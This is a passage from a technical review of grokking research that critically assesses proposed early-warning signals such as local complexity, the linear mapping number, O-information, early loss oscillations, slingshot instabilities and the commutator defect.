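Humayun and colleagues have no theory of why the boundaries leave the data so late. Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, supply part of one, first released in 2024. They define local complexity as the average density of boundaries near the data when every bias receives a little random noise. The noise makes the measure less sensitive to the exact position of each boundary. At an input x, the density is approximately the average over the noise of

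Σ ‖∇zᵢ(x)‖ · ρᵢ(zᵢ(x)).

The sum includes every neuron that affects the output at x. Here zᵢ(x) is the neuron's weighted input before its bias is added, ‖∇zᵢ(x)‖ is how fast that weighted input changes with x, and ρᵢ is the probability density of the noisy threshold at which the neuron switches on.

For example, a neuron with a single input x and z = 2x, whose threshold has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, switches on at x = 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The probability density of this switching point is about 8 at x = 0.5 but only 0.003 at x = 0.7, so the neuron adds complexity only near its boundary.

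Patel and Montúfar prove several inequalities that link this measure to other quantities:

- *Weight norm.* Local complexity is at most a constant times R^L, where L is the number of layers and R is the smallest weight norm with which the network could compute the same function. Halving R in a four-layer network makes this limit 16 times lower.
- *Rank.* A similar limit depends on the number of directions in which each layer's activity can change when the input changes slightly. If the activity has few such directions, the limit is low.
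- *Slope.* Low local complexity limits how steeply the output changes with the input, on average over the data, provided that the later layers do not amplify changes too strongly.

The last inequality is the link to robustness, because a small change to an input has little effect where the output is nearly flat. Patel and Montúfar trained a four-layer network on 1,000 MNIST digits, with starting weights twice their usual size. Local complexity and the average slope both fell late in training as robustness increased. This independently confirms the pattern Humayun and colleagues reported for MNIST, though with a different definition of local complexity.

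The inequalities do not explain the timing. Weight decay may lower the upper bound on local complexity without lowering local complexity itself, and the later layers' amplification can change during training. Patel and Montúfar leave the training dynamics open. Their measure is also more sensitive to the scale of the weights than a count of boundaries. If all weights become very small while the noise stays the same, the noise scatters the boundaries widely and their density near the data falls.

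### Do the networks withstand stronger attacks?

A nearly flat output also makes robustness harder to test. PGD follows the slope of the loss, so it can miss harmful changes to the input when the slope is tiny or misleading. This problem is called *gradient masking*.

*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) uses *AutoAttack*, a combination of several attacks. An answer counts as robust only if it survives all of them. Two are improved versions of PGD, a third looks for the smallest harmful change, and a fourth, Square, searches at random without using gradients.

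They tested a feed-forward network on MNIST with ε = 0.03, a small GPT-style language model trained on Shakespeare with ε = 0.01, and the language model Pythia 160M with ε = 0.001. For the language models, they changed the vectors that represent the text instead of the text itself. In all three models, accuracy under attack rose as local complexity fell. Humayun and colleagues had also found, in one experiment with AutoAttack, that robustness increased during delayed generalization.

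On MNIST, this is good evidence that the late gain in robustness is real. The evidence is weaker for the language models, because Fahradyan and colleagues used Square only on images. The other attacks all rely on gradients, so gradient masking could still affect the result. For their larger image networks, they also limited the perturbations to 0.0025, which is less than one brightness step if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

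The delay was less evident in the Pythia models. Local complexity fell relatively early in training, as robustness rose. Fahradyan and colleagues suggest this is because the training set was much larger, which would fit the earlier finding that more data speeds up region migration.

### Massive activations

Fahradyan and colleagues also propose a mechanism for region migration. Many trained networks develop *massive activations*, a few internal values that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. If a layer receives the list of numbers h, the distance from h to the boundary of a neuron with weights w and bias b is

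|w·h + b| / ‖w‖.

With w = (0.6, 0.8), b = 0 and h = (1, −0.5), the distance is 0.2. If the first entry of h grows to 100, the distance becomes 59.6. One very large value can push an example far from the boundaries of many neurons. In networks with *residual connections*, which add each layer's input to its output, the value also carries over to later layers.

Fahradyan and colleagues prove that a large enough activation removes all region boundaries from a neighbourhood, provided that every neuron's weight on that activation is large enough. The proof does not cover attention or normalization, which transformers use. Omitting normalization is significant because it could shrink the activation again.

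A test of the mechanism compared the effect of zeroing the largest activations in trained networks with that of zeroing the same number of randomly chosen ones. *Consistency* is the share of answers that stay the same under attack, whether or not they are correct.

| Network | Activations set to zero | Accuracy | Consistency | Local complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small image transformer | None | 71.9% | 39.8% | 47.6 |
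| | 4 largest | 59.4% | 21.9% | 62.0 |
| | 4 random | 71.7% | 38.8% | 47.2 |
| Small GPT | None | 63.5% | 59.4% | 11.7 |
| | 4 largest | 26.0% | 2.0% | 43.1 |
| | 4 random | 63.7% | 57.3% | 11.6 |
| Pythia 160M | None | 41.2% | 6.6% | 2,483 |
| | 6 largest | 21.1% | 1.0% | 3,256 |
| | 6 random | 40.6% | 6.1% | 2,518 |

Removing the largest activations raised local complexity in all three networks, so these activations help keep region boundaries away from the data. The comparison is less informative about robustness because removing them also reduced ordinary accuracy. Zeroing random activations is a weak control because most activations are already small. Even the intact Pythia model changed more than 93% of its answers under attack, so its robustness had improved from a very low level.

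These experiments were run on networks that had finished training, so they do not show what makes massive activations appear during training or whether the activations appear before a network groks on ordinary test data. Fahradyan and colleagues list the first question as open.

### The linear mapping number

In *Grokking as Compression* (listed by NeurIPS as *Grokking as Simplification*), Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023) introduced a measure that concerns grokking more directly, the *linear mapping number* (LMN). The LMN generalizes the number of linear regions and also works for smooth networks, where regions have no sharp edges.

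Lᵢⱼ measures how linearly the network's outputs change along a straight line from input i to input j. It is the squared correlation between position on the line and each output, calculated from 21 evenly spaced points and averaged over the outputs. It is 1 if every output changes at a constant rate, and 0 if each traces a symmetric curve that rises and falls again.

These values form a matrix with one row and one column per input, and the LMN is the effective rank of this matrix. Suppose 90 inputs fall into three groups of 30, with perfect straight-line connections inside each group and none between groups. Three singular values equal 30 and the rest are zero, so the LMN is 3. If no two inputs were connected, the LMN would be 90. A linear network has an LMN of 1, however large its weights are.

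Liu and colleagues trained three-layer networks on addition modulo 31, on combining permutations of four objects, and on digit-by-digit XOR of two five-digit binary numbers. They trained on 80% of all possible problems, with a weight decay of 0.2. In modular addition, the network had memorized its training data by step 200 and generalized by step 7,600, and the LMN fell steadily between these steps. In all three tasks, the LMN's relation to the test loss was nearly linear between memorization and generalization, whereas the weight norm's was more complicated.

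The result depends on the layer from which the LMN is measured. Liu and colleagues measured it from the first hidden layer to the output. When they started from the embedding or the second hidden layer, the LMN levelled off soon after memorization and did not indicate that generalization was coming. A low LMN also does not show that a network generalizes, because an untrained network is nearly linear and has a low LMN too.

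In the XOR task, the LMN rose again after the network had generalized, then fell, with turning points at 15 and 20. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network first treats the digit pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0) as the same case, leaving three cases for each of five digits, then separates them to make four, and finally merges them again. They did not examine the network's internal computation to check this. If they are right, the LMN can reveal a change in the solution that test accuracy does not show.

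*A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) links the LMN to local complexity summed over the whole input space, and reports that both keep falling after the training loss has levelled off. This would mean that the boundaries between linear regions become fewer overall during the final phase, as well as moving towards the decision boundary.

The LMN's near-linear relation to test loss makes it a good description of how the network simplifies, but limits its value as a warning. If the LMN changes at the same time as the test loss, it can change before test accuracy only when the test loss does, and anyone with labelled test data can measure that loss directly. The LMN needs no labels, so it could still be useful where none are available. Liu and colleagues report no lead time and do not test whether the LMN also falls in networks that memorize without ever generalizing.

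## Do interactions between neurons carry an earlier signal?

Local complexity and the linear mapping number describe the function that a whole network computes. Other measures describe how its parts relate to each other. Several neurons may hold the same information, or they may hold information that can be read only from the group together. If neurons begin to work as a group before the network generalizes, a measure of their interactions might change before test accuracy does.

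### Information shared by two layers

*Mutual information* measures how much knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y).

Here H(X, Y) is the entropy of the two variables together. If X and Y are copies of one fair coin toss, each has an entropy of 1 bit and so does the pair, so their mutual information is 1 bit. If they are two separate tosses, the pair has an entropy of 2 bits and the mutual information is zero.

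In *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint*, Tan and Huang (2023) applied a version of this to two whole layers rather than to pairs of neurons. For each layer, they made a table of how similar its responses to any two training examples are. They scaled the table's eigenvalues to add up to one and computed their entropy, which is zero if the layer responds to all n examples in the same way and log n if its responses are all perpendicular. To get the mutual information between the layers, they added the entropies of the two tables and subtracted the entropy of a third table, made by multiplying the first two entry by entry. They also added random noise to the inputs, because they expected robustness to matter for grokking.

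The mutual information between the first layer and the output changed sharply as test accuracy rose, both in a network trained on MNIST digits and in a transformer trained on addition modulo 113, so it is a coincident measure.

Tan and Huang also suggest a way to predict grokking before training accuracy reaches 100%. They compute the mutual information with and without noise and take the difference. They hypothesize that a network will grok if this difference is very small or falls sharply. The MNIST network met the first condition and the transformer met the second. Both networks grokked, but Tan and Huang report no result for a network that memorized without generalizing, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. They prove that the difference is small when noise barely changes the network's responses, which connects the measure to robustness but not to later grokking.

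Tan and Huang also checked whether the transformer gave the same answer to a + b and b + a for its training pairs. With ordinary training, it did not do so reliably until it grokked. This check largely repeats the measurement of test accuracy. Once the network has memorized its training pairs, the two answers agree only if it also answers the mirrored pair correctly, and about 70% of the mirrored pairs were unseen because the training set contained only 30% of all pairs.

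### Redundancy, synergy and the O-information

Measures of two variables can miss a dependence among three. For example, the XOR of two fair coin tosses is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Any two of these three variables are independent, but together they determine the third. *Synergy* is information that variables provide only jointly, as in this example, while *redundancy* is information that several variables each provide.

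Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2019) introduced the *O-information* in *Quantifying High-order Interdependencies via Multivariate Extensions of the Mutual Information* to measure the balance between the two. For n variables Z₁, …, Zₙ, it is

Ω = (n − 2) H(Z) + Σ [H(Zⱼ) − H(Z without Zⱼ)],

where H(Z) is the entropy of all the variables together. A positive value means that redundancy dominates, and a negative value means that synergy does.

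| System | Entropy of all three | Entropy of each bit | Entropy of each pair | Ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one random bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 3 × (1 − 1) = +1 |
| Two random bits and their XOR | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 + 3 × (1 − 2) = −1 |

*Characterising directed and undirected metrics of high-order interdependence* (2024) shows that the O-information is always zero for two variables, so it responds only to dependence among three or more. Even then, dependent variables can have an O-information of zero. For example, redundancy and synergy cancel exactly if each of three variables contains one bit from the first system and one from the second.

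Modular addition is an extreme case of synergy, because neither input alone gives any information about the sum. *Bias in O-Information Estimation* (Gehlen, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that three variables with K possible values each reach the lowest possible O-information when two are random and the third is their sum modulo K. This minimum is −log₂ K, or −6.6 bits for K = 97. But the neurons of a network that has learned the task need not be synergistic, because many of them could carry copies of the same result.

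### Phases of synergy during training

Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, tracked the O-information in a two-layer network that learned addition modulo 97. They trained it on 40% of the pairs, with five random seeds per setting, and measured its 250 hidden neurons as follows:

1. They sorted the neurons into 10 clusters with similar activity and treated each cluster as one variable.
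2. They estimated the O-information of every combination of clusters. There are 968 combinations of three or more.
3. They took the lowest value, with its sign reversed, as the network's synergy, and the highest value as its redundancy. The clusters in the lowest-scoring combination form the *synergistic sub-network*.

With a weight decay of 0.1, they distinguish five phases:

| Phase | Synergy | Redundancy | Other changes |
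|---|---|---|---|
| Feature learning | Low | High | |
| Emergence | Rises | Falls | Test loss peaks and the synergistic sub-network grows |
| Divergence | Falls | Falls | Test loss has a small second peak and the sub-network shrinks |
| Delayed emergence | Rises rapidly | Rises rapidly | The sub-network grows again |
| Decoupling | Falls | Rises | Test accuracy rises |

Clauw and colleagues interpret the rise in synergy as the network combining features into a general solution, and the later fall as the network removing connections it does not need. With a weight decay of 2, synergy peaked higher and decoupling followed without the two phases in between. Networks with enlarged starting weights and no weight decay also went straight to an emergence phase, but their redundancy dropped well before synergy rose.

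In this account, synergy rises before test accuracy does, but it would be hard to use as an early warning. With low weight decay, synergy peaked twice, and only the second peak led directly to generalization. Someone watching the first peak could not have known that another would follow. Clauw and colleagues give no lead times, and they drew the boundaries between phases from completed curves.

The first peak in synergy coincided with a peak in the test loss. *Two Speeds of Learning* says that the phases match the overall behaviour of the training and test loss, but that the measure does not explain why generalization is delayed. Clauw and colleagues want to find out whether the phases could explain the loss oscillations that other researchers have observed in grokking networks.

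### Does an early peak predict grokking?

Clauw and colleagues claim that a small peak in synergy early in training predicts whether a network will grok. Networks with a weight decay of 0.1 or 2 had such a peak and grokked, while networks with a weight decay of 10 or 50 had lower synergy and did not grok.

The second group is a poor comparison. At the learning rate of 0.03, a weight decay of 10 removes 30% (0.03 × 10) of every weight at each step. A weight decay of 50 removes 150%, which halves every weight and reverses its sign. These networks may well be unable to learn even their training data. Clauw and colleagues plot the networks' training accuracy but do not discuss whether the networks memorized anything. If the networks did not, low synergy may only show that training failed, which training accuracy would show more simply.

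A second comparison varied the scale of the starting weights. Networks with eight times the usual scale had a peak in synergy and grokked. At the usual scale, and at a much larger one (5 in the text but 50 in the plot), synergy dropped quickly and did not recover. Across all the comparisons, three settings led to grokking and four did not, so the two groups also differ in how they were trained. A stronger test would use runs that differ only in their random seed, like the eight-layer networks in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*.

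The clustering could also produce part of the signal. The method always makes 10 clusters, however many distinct kinds of neuron there are. If a network has only five kinds, some clusters will be near-copies and look redundant. If it later develops 20 kinds, the method will merge neurons that behave differently. The O-information could then change because the clusters fit the network less well. Clauw and colleagues acknowledge that their clusters may not fully capture how the neurons are organized.

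The measured synergy may also leave out the kind of interaction that motivates the measure, because of how Clauw and colleagues estimated the entropies. They used a *Gaussian copula*, which replaces each variable's values with values of the same rank from a bell curve and then calculates all entropies from the correlations. In the XOR example every correlation between two bits is zero, so this method would give an O-information of 0 instead of −1. It can detect simpler synergy, such as a variable that is the sum of two independent ones plus noise.

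Clauw and colleagues themselves write that the prediction needs more models and statistical tests.

### Training the synergistic neurons alone

Clauw and colleagues tested whether synergy contributes to generalization by training the synergistic sub-network from the emergence phase with all other neurons set to zero. For comparison, they also trained the neurons outside it.

With a weight decay of 2, the synergistic sub-network grokked in fewer epochs than the full network. With enlarged starting weights, it grokked at about the same time as the full network. With a weight decay of 0.1, the sub-network taken from the delayed emergence phase performed about as well as the full network, but its accuracy rose less suddenly.

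Clauw and colleagues see this as preliminary evidence of a causal link. But they also report that, in the networks that went straight to an emergence phase, the synergistic neurons did not perform very differently from the others. If most groups of neurons can learn the task when trained alone, the synergistic group's success does not show that synergy matters. The experiment also lacks a comparison with randomly chosen sub-networks of the same size, which would show how much of the faster grokking comes from using a smaller network.

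### Redundant outputs in a tensor network

Pomarico, Cilli and colleagues (2025), in *Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking in tensor network multi-class classification*, measured the O-information of a model's outputs, rather than of its neurons. Their model is a *tensor network*, a chain of small arrays of numbers with one array per input feature. Training moves back and forth along the chain, and each round trip is called a *sweep*. The model gives each input three scores, one per class.

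They trained it on two tasks. In the first, it sorted images from the Fashion-MNIST dataset, reduced to 6 × 6 pixels, into dresses, sneakers and bags. In the second, it distinguished cropland, olive trees and grapevines using 43 features from satellite measurements.

| | Clothing images | Satellite data |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Test accuracy near 90% for sneakers, slightly lower for dresses, below 10% for bags | Test accuracy between about 28% and 50% per class |
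| Main transition | Sweep 8 to 9 | Around sweep 46 |
| O-information before | Strongly negative | Strongly negative |
| O-information after | Positive | Still negative |

On the clothing images, the three scores became redundant as accuracy improved, so the O-information changed along with accuracy, not before it. Pomarico and colleagues also point to a moderate peak one sweep before the jump. This peak cannot be used to predict generalization, because it also appeared in the satellite task, where the model overfitted.

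It is doubtful that the clothing task shows grokking. Training accuracy levelled off near 70%, so the model never fitted its training data, and its accuracy on bags was worse than chance. Pomarico and colleagues call the change "grokking-like" in their discussion.

Pomarico and colleagues also measured *transfer entropy*, which is how much the past of one series helps predict the next value of another, beyond what the second series' own past provides. Each series recorded how strongly an input feature contributed to a class during training. In the clearest result, changes for sneakers helped predict changes for dresses two to three sweeps later, and this effect was stronger than between the corresponding classes in the satellite task. The difference between the tasks had a *z-score* (its size relative to the spread of the values) of about 1.5, below the usual threshold of about 2. It rose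 to 2.8 for a selected set of features, but this was one of many comparisons. The researchers calculated transfer entropy from the whole training run, so it cannot give a warning in this form.

### What the O-information can show about emergence

Clauw and colleagues describe grokking as an "emergent" transition, in which neurons do something together that they cannot do separately. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose a stricter criterion, under which a system's behaviour is emergent only if its parts jointly carry information about a relevant outcome that no part carries alone. Measuring the O-information of hidden neurons alone is not enough to show this, because the formula does not include the correct answer. Any synergy it detects could concern details of the training pairs that have nothing to do with addition.

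*Partial information decomposition* divides the information that two sources provide about an outcome into a part unique to each source, a redundant part and a synergistic part. Ordinary mutual information gives only three equations for these four parts, so researchers have to add a definition of redundancy, and they have not agreed on one. The number of parts also grows so fast that a full decomposition becomes intractable with six or more sources. For larger systems, Riedl and Rosas accept the O-information as a summary under several conditions.

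The O-information measures the balance between redundancy and synergy, so it can fall because synergy grows or because redundancy shrinks. Riedl and Rosas therefore recommend also reporting the total strength of dependence. Clauw and colleagues took the highest and lowest values over many combinations, but each of those values still reflects both redundancy and synergy. Riedl and Rosas also ask for a comparison with random data of the same size, which Clauw and colleagues do not report. Even a reliable measurement of synergy describes only how neurons behave together. To show that synergy causes an ability, researchers have to intervene, for instance by removing the neurons involved.

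Random baselines are important because small samples can create apparent synergy. Gehlen and colleagues simulated three independent variables, each sorted into 50 bins. With 10,000 samples, the estimated O-information averaged −3.11 bits instead of zero, more than halfway to the minimum of −5.64. Most of the 125,000 possible combinations never appear in the sample, which makes the joint entropy seem too low and pushes the O-information down. For truly synergistic variables, the error went in the opposite direction. These figures apply only to binned data, as the Gaussian copula has different errors. In a study that uses bins, the error could change as the neurons become more dependent during training, and this alone could move the O-information curve.

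Riedl and Rosas also predict that, in grokking, redundancy will dominate during memorization and synergy will take over abruptly when the network generalizes. They expect this because a task such as XOR, much like the sparse parity problem of Barak and colleagues, gives individual weights almost no useful gradient until several of them are coordinated. They cite Clauw and colleagues as partial support, but the timing in that experiment does not fit well. Synergy rose before test accuracy did, then fell as accuracy rose, while redundancy increased. The clothing classifier also moved from synergy to redundancy, though the shift was in its outputs.

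They propose to test the prediction by tracking the O-information of the hidden neurons throughout training. The prediction would fail if the O-information changed smoothly along with training accuracy. It would hold if the O-information switched from positive to negative during the jump in test accuracy, and if penalizing the O-information delayed the jump. Even then, the switch would happen at the same time as the jump, so it would not be an early signal.

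## Can the first steps of the training loss predict whether a network will grok?

The training loss is the easiest signal to track because every training program already computes it. A researcher can follow it without test data or access to the weights. Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) claim in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* that oscillations in the loss during the first few hundred steps show whether a network will generalize thousands of steps later.

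The aim of predicting grokking from the early training loss is to save computing time. Networks grok only with certain combinations of learning rate and weight decay, and finding these combinations takes many long runs. Training 100 combinations for 10,000 steps each takes a million steps. If 400 steps were enough to recognize the combinations that won't lead to grokking, the first screening would take 40,000 steps.

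### Measuring an oscillation

Notsawo and colleagues treat the loss as a signal that varies over time. To describe it they use three quantities that Hjorth introduced in 1970 for recordings of brain waves:

- *Activity* is the variance of the signal, the average squared distance from its mean.
- *Mobility* is the square root of the activity of the signal's rate of change divided by the activity of the signal itself. Faster oscillations have a higher mobility.
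- *Complexity* describes how far the signal's shape departs from a pure sine wave.

A sine wave A sin(ωt) has an activity of A²/2. Its rate of change, Aω cos(ωt), has an activity of A²ω²/2, so the wave's mobility is ω. Notsawo and colleagues give complexity as the mobility of the rate of change, which is also ω for a sine wave, so their measure varies with frequency. The usual definition divides this value by the mobility of the original signal, which gives 1 for every sine wave and more for any other shape.

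| Signal | Activity | Mobility | Complexity, their formula | Complexity, usual definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height 0.1, period 40 steps | 0.005 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 1 |
| Height 0.1, period 20 steps | 0.005 | 0.314 | 0.314 | 1 |
| Height 0.2, period 20 steps | 0.020 | 0.314 | 0.314 | 1 |
| Sum of two waves of height 0.1, periods 60 and 20 | 0.010 | 0.234 | 0.300 | 1.28 |

The mistake does not affect the main result, because Notsawo and colleagues compare test accuracy only with activity. They also call activity the *spectral energy*. A Fourier transform splits a signal into waves of different frequencies, and if the signal's mean is zero, the energies of these waves add up to its activity.

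Slow changes in the loss cause a more serious problem. A network that gives all 97 answers the same probability has a loss of about 4.6. If the loss falls from 4.6 to zero in a straight line, its variance is about 1.8, over 300 times that of an oscillation with amplitude 0.1. Unless a filter removes the downward trend first, activity mostly measures how the loss falls. Notsawo and colleagues say they remove slow components with a low-pass filter, but a low-pass filter would keep them. Their abstract also describes the signature as the strength of the low-frequency components, so it is unclear how much of the measured activity comes from oscillation.

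### The first 400 steps and the final accuracy

The experiments used a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 weights outside its embedding. It learned either addition modulo 97 or the combination of permutations of five objects. Each step used the whole training set, so random batches could not cause fluctuations in the loss.

Notsawo and colleagues tested the prediction by varying the learning rate and weight decay over a grid. The defaults were 0.0001 and 1, respectively. They trained on half of the data in the main comparison and on other fractions in the appendix. For each combination, they recorded the activity of the training loss over the first 400 steps and the test accuracy at step 10,000.

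They report that the two grids look similar when plotted as heat maps, and conclude that the early signature can serve as a proxy for later grokking. They give no correlation, threshold or error rate. The direction of the relationship is also uncertain. In the abstract they say that certain early oscillations mean grokking can be expected, but in the main text they allow that either a positive or a negative correlation could be informative. Without knowing the direction, someone screening new runs can't tell whether to keep those with high or low activity.

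Notsawo and colleagues cite as support a 2019 study by Jiang and colleagues of more than 40 complexity measures. According to Notsawo and colleagues' summary, difficulty early in optimization was associated with better final generalization, but the behaviour of the loss after it reached a certain value was not. The study examined generalization broadly, not grokking.

The outcome they predict is broader than grokking. They count every run that generalizes, even if test accuracy rises soon after training accuracy. They also count a run as a failure if it has not generalized when training stops, although it might have done so later. Their own estimates show how much this matters. When r percent of the data is used for training, they estimate that addition takes

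1.09 × 10¹⁵ × r^(−7.73) + 1,443

steps to generalize. This gives about 1,500 steps for 50% of the data, 5,600 for 30% and 97,000 for 20%. A typical successful run with 20% of the data would therefore still be on its plateau at step 10,000. For permutations, their estimate is about 18,000 steps even with half of the data. Settings also shift these times considerably, since their example of grokking on addition with half of the data took about 7,000 steps.

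In that example, training accuracy was almost perfect before step 300, so a 400-step window mostly covers the period when the network fits its training data and includes only a little of the plateau.

### Oscillation and the shape of the loss

Notsawo and colleagues connect the oscillations to the *loss landscape*, the surface formed by the loss over all possible weights. Gradient descent can only lower the loss when its steps are very small, but it can overshoot when they are larger. For a single weight w with loss ½hw², where h is the curvature, each step with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηh, so the loss grows if h exceeds 2/η.

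Suppose h is 15. A learning rate of 0.1 multiplies the weight by −0.5 at each step, so the loss falls to a quarter. A learning rate of 0.2 multiplies it by −2, so the loss quadruples. The landscape is the same in both cases, but only the second run is unstable. An oscillating loss therefore reflects the learning rate as well as the landscape.

They computed the loss along straight lines through weight space to picture the landscape. With 30% of the data, a line towards the final solution passed through two minima of the training loss, only one of which also had a low test loss. In their account, the network is in the other minimum while it memorizes, and it groks when it escapes. The path between the minima runs through a valley that is flat in some directions and steep in others, and the network bounces between the steep sides while it moves slowly along the floor.

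These plots are suggestive, but they show only a few lines through a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions. Lines in random directions showed no obstacles. Training also need not follow a straight line, so it may never meet an obstacle found on one. Notsawo and colleagues themselves advise caution in reading the plots.

They also tried to reduce the oscillations directly, by limiting the length of the gradient or by using a very low learning rate. Each change made the spikes in the loss smaller and slowed generalization without preventing it. Both changes can also make the weights change more slowly, so the longer delay does not show that oscillation helps the network generalize.

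### Are these oscillations slingshots?

The prediction grew out of *The Slingshot Mechanism* (Thilak, Littwin and colleagues, 2022), which found that networks trained without weight decay go through repeated cycles late in training. In each cycle, called a *slingshot*, the weight norm of the last layer grows rapidly, the training loss spikes, and the norm then levels off. In the paper's experiments without explicit regularization, grokking occurred almost exclusively at the onset of slingshots.

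Slingshots occur with *adaptive optimizers* such as Adam and AdamW, which divide each gradient by a running average of its recent size. A small constant ε in the denominator limits how much this division can enlarge a step. When Thilak and colleagues raised ε from the usual 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵, a network learning modular division had no slingshots and had not generalized after 500,000 updates.

Two papers from 2026 trace slingshots to rounding errors. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, and Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, describe the main steps in much the same way:

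1. After memorization, the network becomes ever more confident, and the correct answer's logit pulls away from the others.
2. Once the gap reaches about 16.6, the total probability of all wrong answers is about 0.00000006. The usual 32-bit arithmetic loses so small a number when it adds it to 1.
3. The gradient for the correct answer then becomes exactly zero, while tiny gradients for the wrong answers remain.
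4. As the gradients stay tiny, Adam's running average shrinks.
5. When some examples fall back below the gap, their gradients suddenly return. Adam divides them by the shrunken average and takes a huge step.

Liu and colleagues calculate an update of 0.0004 per weight at this point, compared with a typical 0.00001 just before. Computing only the loss in 64-bit arithmetic removed the spikes.

Under this explanation, slingshots are unlikely to be the source of the early signal. Thilak and colleagues report that slingshots typically appear long after the network has fitted its training data, whereas Notsawo and colleagues measure the loss while the network is still fitting the data or has just finished. In a run by Barron and colleagues on a different arithmetic task, the logits did not reach the critical gap until around step 1,250.

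Liu and colleagues also separated early instability from slingshots in one experiment. A narrow network trained in 32-bit arithmetic had loss spikes early and late in training. With 64-bit arithmetic, the late spikes disappeared but the early oscillations remained. Liu and colleagues attribute the early oscillations to the *edge of stability*, a regime in which the curvature rises to the limit set by the learning rate and then stays near it. The example with h = 15 shows this kind of overshooting, which can begin within the first few hundred steps.

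The two effects also depend differently on the learning rate. Liu and colleagues found slingshots more often at lower learning rates, while Notsawo and colleagues write that higher learning rates increase oscillations, though not necessarily in the early steps.

### Grokking without slingshots

Even a reliable detector of slingshots would predict grokking poorly. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) notes that Nanda and colleagues had already shown networks can grok without them. Barron and colleagues eliminated slingshots by correcting the rounding error. With a weight decay of 1, their network for addition modulo 31 then grokked faster with all five random seeds, and its average final test accuracy rose from 94% to 100%.

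Without weight decay or LayerNorm, a single slingshot cut test accuracy from 61% to 23% on the task a² + b² modulo 97, while the corrected version of the run went on to reach 85%. Slingshots may still help in some networks. In Liu and colleagues' modular division run without weight decay, test accuracy rose a step with each spike and eventually reached 100%. Barron and colleagues suggest that when a network has LayerNorm before its output layer and no weight decay, each slingshot enlarges the weights, which makes later updates relatively smaller, as if the learning rate had been lowered.

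Slingshots also occur without grokking. Liu and colleagues saw them in all 20 of their CIFAR-10 runs, which used four types of network. A detector would have raised a false alarm on every run, because ordinary image classification has no delayed jump to predict.

Thilak and colleagues observed no slingshots with plain gradient descent. If slingshots produce the early signal, the method would predict that no network trained this way ever groks. That prediction would be correct for their own transformer, which did not generalize in 1.5 million steps of gradient descent with momentum at any of three learning rates, but wrong for ridge regression, where Xu and colleagues proved that grokking occurs. Ridge regression uses a squared-error loss, so this rounding error cannot arise. If the signal comes from the edge of stability instead, plain gradient descent can also produce it, and the method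 might work there too. Notsawo and colleagues used AdamW, so their results do not distinguish between these two explanations.

### A signal or a record of the settings?

The comparison across the grid may have a simpler explanation, which is that the learning rate affects both the early loss and the outcome. Notsawo and colleagues found generalization mostly at low learning rates and low weight decay. They also report that raising the learning rate speeds up grokking, up to a limit that depends on weight decay.

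Suppose networks grok at learning rates of 0.0001 and 0.0003 but not at 0.001 and 0.003, and activity rises steadily with the learning rate. A threshold on activity would then separate the two groups perfectly, but the experimenter could have made the same prediction from the learning rate before training started. Activity is useful only if it improves on a prediction made from the settings.

The heat maps compare settings rather than random seeds, so they cannot show whether the early training loss predicts if a given network will grok. Predicting this for new tasks or networks would also require choosing a threshold in advance, because the size of the loss and the time it takes to fall vary across tasks and networks.

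Even if the signal did improve on the settings, it would predict whether a network groks, not when. The method makes its prediction at step 400 in every run, and the prediction is the same for a network that groks at step 7,000 as for one that groks at step 70,000. Howe, who uses the oscillation feature as a baseline in a forecasting benchmark, therefore calls the method a "whether-classifier". No one appears to have published a replication of the 2023 result or a failure to replicate it.

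## Do gradients or internal representations change before grokking?

The early oscillations of the training loss can at best indicate whether a run will grok, not when. Several recent papers propose signals that are meant to appear at a particular moment during the plateau, so others can check how long before grokking each one appears. Some come from gradients and others from the network's *representations*, the lists of numbers it computes for each input before its last layer. Unlike Sivasankar's synchronization measure, none of these signals requires knowing the algorithm the network learns.

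### The order of two updates

Each update changes the weights, and this changes the gradient for the next batch of examples. The *commutator defect* measures how much the result of two updates depends on their order. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, computes it as follows:

1. Draw two random batches, A and B, from the training data.
2. From the current weights, update on A and then on B. Call the result θ_AB.
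3. Return to the same starting weights and update on B and then on A. Call the result θ_BA.
4. Compare the two results:

D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ · ‖ηg_B‖).

Here g_A and g_B are the gradients at the starting weights, and η is a fixed step size of 0.001. Each pair of batches takes four gradient computations, so measuring five pairs every 100 steps adds about 20% to the training compute. The method needs no test data.

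Xu treats the defect as a measure of how curved the loss landscape is. If the gradient is the same everywhere nearby, the order of the updates makes no difference. But the defect also depends on the size of the gradients. Suppose a network has a single weight w, with loss ½w² on batch A and ½(w − 0.1)² on batch B, and η is 0.1.

| Starting weight | Result of A then B | Result of B then A | Difference | Product of the first updates | Defect |
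|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.820 | 0.819 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 0.172 | 0.171 | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 5 |

The curvature is the same in both rows, but the defect is 45 times larger in the second because the gradients are smaller. Gradients usually shrink as a network fits its training data. So part of a rise in the defect may reflect memorization, although real losses are more complicated than this example.

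### How much warning does the defect give?

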